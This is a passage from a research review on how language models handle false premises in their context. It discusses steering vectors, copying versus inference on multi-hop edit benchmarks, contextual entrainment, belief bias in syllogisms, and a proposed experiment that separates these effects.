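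| COIECD | 35.5 | 34.1 | 14.8 |
| Opinion prompt | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 |
| Context-DPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 |
| ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| ContextFocus and opinion prompt | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 |

COIECD is the only decoding method in this comparison. Anand and colleagues didn't run context-aware decoding, which usually has a much larger effect on knowledge conflicts than COIECD, so it is unclear whether ContextFocus would beat it here.

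The opinion prompt did about as well as the steering vector on single-step questions, but steering did much better on multi-step questions. Adding the prompt to steering made the multi-step results worse.

The gain from steering doesn't shrink consistently as the number of steps grows. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 36 points with one step, 24 with several steps and one false fact, and 41 when every fact was false. On the same three parts, Mistral 7B gained 9, 11 and 15 points, and Llama 3.1 70B gained 19, 10 and 12. But all three parts put the final answer in the prompt, so these results can't show whether the gain shrinks when the model can't just copy the answer.

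The steered replies that Anand and colleagues print look like copying. In one case, the prompt says that Batman originated from France and that the official language of France is Irish, then asks for the official language of Batman's country of origin. Unsteered Llama replied that France's official language is French, not Irish. It didn't dispute the first claim, and may have combined it with what it knew about France. With steering, it answered "The official language of France is Irish", a sentence taken from the prompt. Steering also halved the average length of Llama's replies, from 31 tokens to 16.

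In another case, the context describes the first Harry Potter book and the question is about the prophecy in the fifth. Unsteered Llama answered from memory. With steering, it replied that the text contained no prophecy. Anand and colleagues present this as a success because the model stayed within the context. On the river question, the same behaviour would be a failure because the model could not get from Lyon to the Rhône using the context alone.

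The result also depends on the questions used to build the vector. When Anand and colleagues used ConFiQA's own training questions, Llama scored only 55%, 44% and 26% on the three parts, even though those questions are more similar to the test questions than NQ-Swap's.

### Tests that mix copying and inference

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests edited facts with questions that each follow a chain of facts, one or more of which have changed. A model can't answer some of these questions by copying. In an example from Bi and colleagues, the prompt makes Jared Kushner a citizen of Canada and asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. The answer, Ottawa, isn't in the prompt. In another of their examples, the answer is Volkswagen Group, which the prompt gives as the owner of Chevrolet. *K-Edit* (2025) describes a question with two edits, which move the series *True Detective*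 to ABC and ABC's headquarters to Los Angeles. The answer, Los Angeles, is again part of an edit.

A total score on MQuAKE mixes the two kinds of question. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024), which combined a contrastive decoding rule with examples of edits in the prompt, reports totals of 91.3% and 84.6% for chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A method could raise its total just by copying better, so it would help to score the inferred answers separately. *CRiT-QA* (2026) makes copying less reliable in another way. It rewrites the paragraphs behind a multi-step question to support a false chain of facts and adds distractors that can mislead a model that skips the chain.

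The best evidence that a steered model can reason from a premise still comes from the arithmetic questions in which Minder and colleagues required the model to calculate with a false premise instead of copying it.

### Words that gain probability by appearing in the prompt

If steering mainly makes a model repeat words, the model may not be treating the premise as a claim. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a word becomes more likely as an answer just because it occurs in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. After "Japan is in Asia", Llama 3.1 8B gave "Asia" a higher probability as the continent of Greece. Even a random word, such as "Promotion", became more likely as the answer to the question that followed. These words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

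On this account, the premise "The capital of France is Lyon" works by exposing the model to the word "Lyon", so the sentence's claim would hardly matter. Steering amplifies that exposure.

Entrainment alone looks too weak to explain most premise-following. In Niu and colleagues' test on capitals, the distracting city's average rank among possible next tokens rose from 1,757 to 38, but the correct city still ranked first. The correct city's logit was on average 7.7 higher than the distracting city's, which corresponds to a probability about 2,200 times as large. The margin was much narrower for some other facts, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit, where it was 0.97, a ratio of 2.6.

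The prompt's meaning also has an effect. A false distractor, such as "Japan is in Africa", raised the probability of its last word more than a true one did. Shih and colleagues' colour prompts are stronger evidence. Qwen2.5-7B followed a confident claim far more often than a rumour containing the same colour word, so exposure to the word can't account for the difference.

Niu and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible for entrainment. They trained a mask that switches heads on and off to widen the gap between the correct answer and the distractor, with a penalty for each head removed. For capitals, the mask selected 36 of Llama's 1,024 heads. Zeroing the outputs of those heads dropped the distracting city to an average rank of 1,290 and lowered scores on tests of arithmetic, spelling and translation by at most 3 points.

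The mask selected different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, from 30 for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against Jin and colleagues' division of heads into memory heads and context heads. But *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Niu and colleagues searched for these heads in only one model. It also found that entrainment affects both the opinions a model expresses and its factual answers.

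Niu and colleagues gave Llama the sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and asked for the capital of Nigeria. Moscow ranked fourth among the possible answers and Berlin second, although the prompt never mentions Berlin. This supports the earlier concern that a mention of Lyon could produce "Rhône" by association alone, so the river question needs a control prompt that mentions Lyon without making it the capital.

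None of these experiments involves a knowledge conflict, since the question is never about the subject of the distracting sentence. It is therefore unknown how much entrainment contributes when a premise contradicts a known fact, and it could contribute more in a steered model. To test this, a researcher could apply the same edit after a false premise naming Lyon, after an irrelevant mention of Lyon and after the bare word "Lyon". An edit that amplifies entrainment should make "Lyon" more likely in all three cases, while one that makes the model accept premises should do so mainly after the false premise. Farahani and colleagues' copying edit behaved more like entrainment, since it made models answer with a word from an irrelevant sentence.

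### Reasoning in counterfactual worlds

Models can have trouble with false premises even when they write out their reasoning. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems and told them to use only the premises. One set, CounterLogic, contains 1,800 arguments in nine logical forms. Its statements use nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and half of them reverse the order, as in "all cats are Siamese."

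The models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with known facts and 58% when it didn't. Adding steps to an argument didn't widen this gap, but the gap varied with the argument's form. It was small for "if P then Q; P; so Q" and over 30 points for some forms that involve negation, such as "P or Q; not P; so Q".

Joishy and colleagues suggest that the models can do the logic but fail to set aside their beliefs. Their main comparison can't establish this because it covers only valid arguments. A model that reasons worse from false premises would show the same gap as a model that reasons equally well but accepts believable conclusions more readily. Invalid arguments would separate the two, because the first model would do worse when the conclusion is unbelievable and the second when it is believable.

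The proposed remedy is a prompt called Flag & Reason, which asks the model whether the conclusion is factually believable before asking whether it follows. It reduced the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The prompt makes the model state its belief first and then judge the argument separately, whereas methods that favour the context try to keep the memorized fact out of the answer.

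*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) traces how models complete a syllogism and identifies three stages. Given "All robins are birds. All birds are animals. Therefore, all robins are", the model first tends to repeat the first premise, which would give "birds". It then suppresses "birds", the term the two premises share, and finally some attention heads move the correct word, "animals", to the output. The same circuit is still necessary when the arguments are about everyday things. According to Akinfaderin and Diallo, who summarize this work, additional heads encode beliefs that can contaminate the circuit's result.

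An engineer might therefore reduce belief bias by switching off the additional heads and leaving the circuit alone. A context-favouring edit could instead damage the circuit. PH3 seems to work largely by removing heads that suppress copying, and the circuit depends on suppressing a repeated word. If the same heads do both, pruning them would make the model finish the argument with "birds". This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

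### What each explanation predicts for syllogisms

No published study appears to have applied a context-favouring intervention to syllogisms and reported results for all four combinations of validity and plausibility. Valentino and colleagues come closest, but their vector separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones, rather than reliance on context from reliance on memory.

The invented reasoner from the earlier discussion of criterion shifts, with its balanced threshold, illustrates the possible effects of such an edit. Because the prompt states the conclusion and a compliant model accepts it, more compliance raises the strength of every argument by 1, which is half the distance between the average valid argument and the average invalid one. The first four columns give the percentage of correct verdicts.

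| Effect of the edit | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 93.3 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| More compliance | 99.4 | 93.3 | 30.9 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 22.2 |
| Belief bias removed | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 0 |
| Validity counts double | 99.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 99.4 | 96.3 | 6.1 |

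Accuracy on valid arguments with implausible conclusions rises in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them, even though such arguments seem like the natural test of reasoning from false premises. A study that used only valid arguments would show that compliance cut the gap between plausible and implausible conclusions from 24 points to 6, but would miss the 8-point fall in the model's overall accuracy.

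Invalid arguments with plausible conclusions are more informative. Accuracy on them drops sharply if the edit increases compliance, and rises if it removes belief bias or gives validity more influence. Valid arguments with plausible conclusions help separate the last two effects. Accuracy on them falls if the edit removes belief bias, because belief no longer helps the model, and rises if the edit gives validity more influence.

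An edit that only helps a model find and copy an answer might change nothing, as in the first row. The effect of entrainment is harder to predict, because the prompt usually contains both "valid" and "invalid". If entrainment favours one of these words, perhaps the one nearer the end, swapping their order in the instructions should reverse the effect.

The experiment needs a model that still shows some belief bias. Poddar and colleagues found very little in their best models, so a small open model would be more suitable, and researchers could also edit its activations. They should derive the steering vector and set its strength using only knowledge-conflict questions. If they tuned either on syllogisms, an improvement might come from the labelled verdicts rather than from a preference for the context.
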